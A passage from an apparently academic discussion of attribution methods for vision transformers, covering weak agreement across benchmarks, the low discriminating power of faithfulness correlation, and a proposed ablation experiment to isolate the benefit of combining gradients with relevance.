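Even a consistent ranking of methods may hold for only one kind of network. Across the eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the average correlation between rankings in the box test was 0.35. That benchmark includes AttnLRP but neither Transformer Attribution nor GAE. *HiLRP* (2026), which introduces a new method, compares 14 older ones on ten networks and reports that each fails on at least one network family.

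Agreement is also weak evidence if the tests can't distinguish between methods. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the total attribution removed. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, its averages were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p=0.57$). *HiLRP* also found that faithfulness correlation didn't separate the methods. Each set in *Does Explainability Transfer?* contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which may be too few to affect the output much.

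A faithful map may still not help anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score all poorly predicted how useful a method was in practice.

### A test of the combination itself

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of combining gradients and relevance, because the methods also differ in their layers, resolution and rules. A suitable experiment would keep everything else fixed and change only what enters each attention map. The structure of Transformer Attribution allows six versions:

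| | Nothing else | Attention weights | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gradient | Uniform map | Similar to rollout | Relevance alone |
| With gradient | Gradient alone | GAE | Transformer Attribution |

All six would use the same blocks, remove negative values in the same way and enlarge the map identically. If $s$ is a version's score, the benefit of the combination is

$$s(\text{gradient and relevance})-\max\big(s(\text{gradient}),\,s(\text{relevance})\big).$$

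Comparing Transformer Attribution with GAE would then show whether relevance adds anything that attention weights don't. A seventh version could multiply the gradient for one class by the relevance for another. If it scored the same as the normal version, the relevance would be adding no useful class information.

The pictures should contain two objects from clearly different classes, A and B, placed randomly but close enough for their edges to share a coarse grid cell. Following Hesse and colleagues, the experimenter would first fine-tune the network on pictures with random groups of small patches missing. Groups are needed because removing a single small patch has too little effect. The experimenter would then remove such groups from new pictures and record the change in $S_A-S_B$, the difference between the two logits, so that evidence supporting both classes equally cancels out.

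Each method's prediction for a group of patches is the group's total in the map for class A minus its total in the map for class B, after rescaling both maps to the same sum. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured changes. A method that gives the same map for both classes predicts no difference for any group, so it would score zero. Large groups of neighbouring patches would test whether the map highlights the right object, and small groups near the boundary would test its detail.

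Vision transformers allow this test only down to the size of a patch. To find out whether relevance adds finer detail, researchers should run the same comparison on a convolutional network, switching AGF's starting point, gradient terms and input-independent term on and off separately. They should also include a finished relevance map multiplied once by a Grad-CAM map. If AGF did no better than that product near object boundaries, there would be little reason to combine gradients and relevance at every layer.
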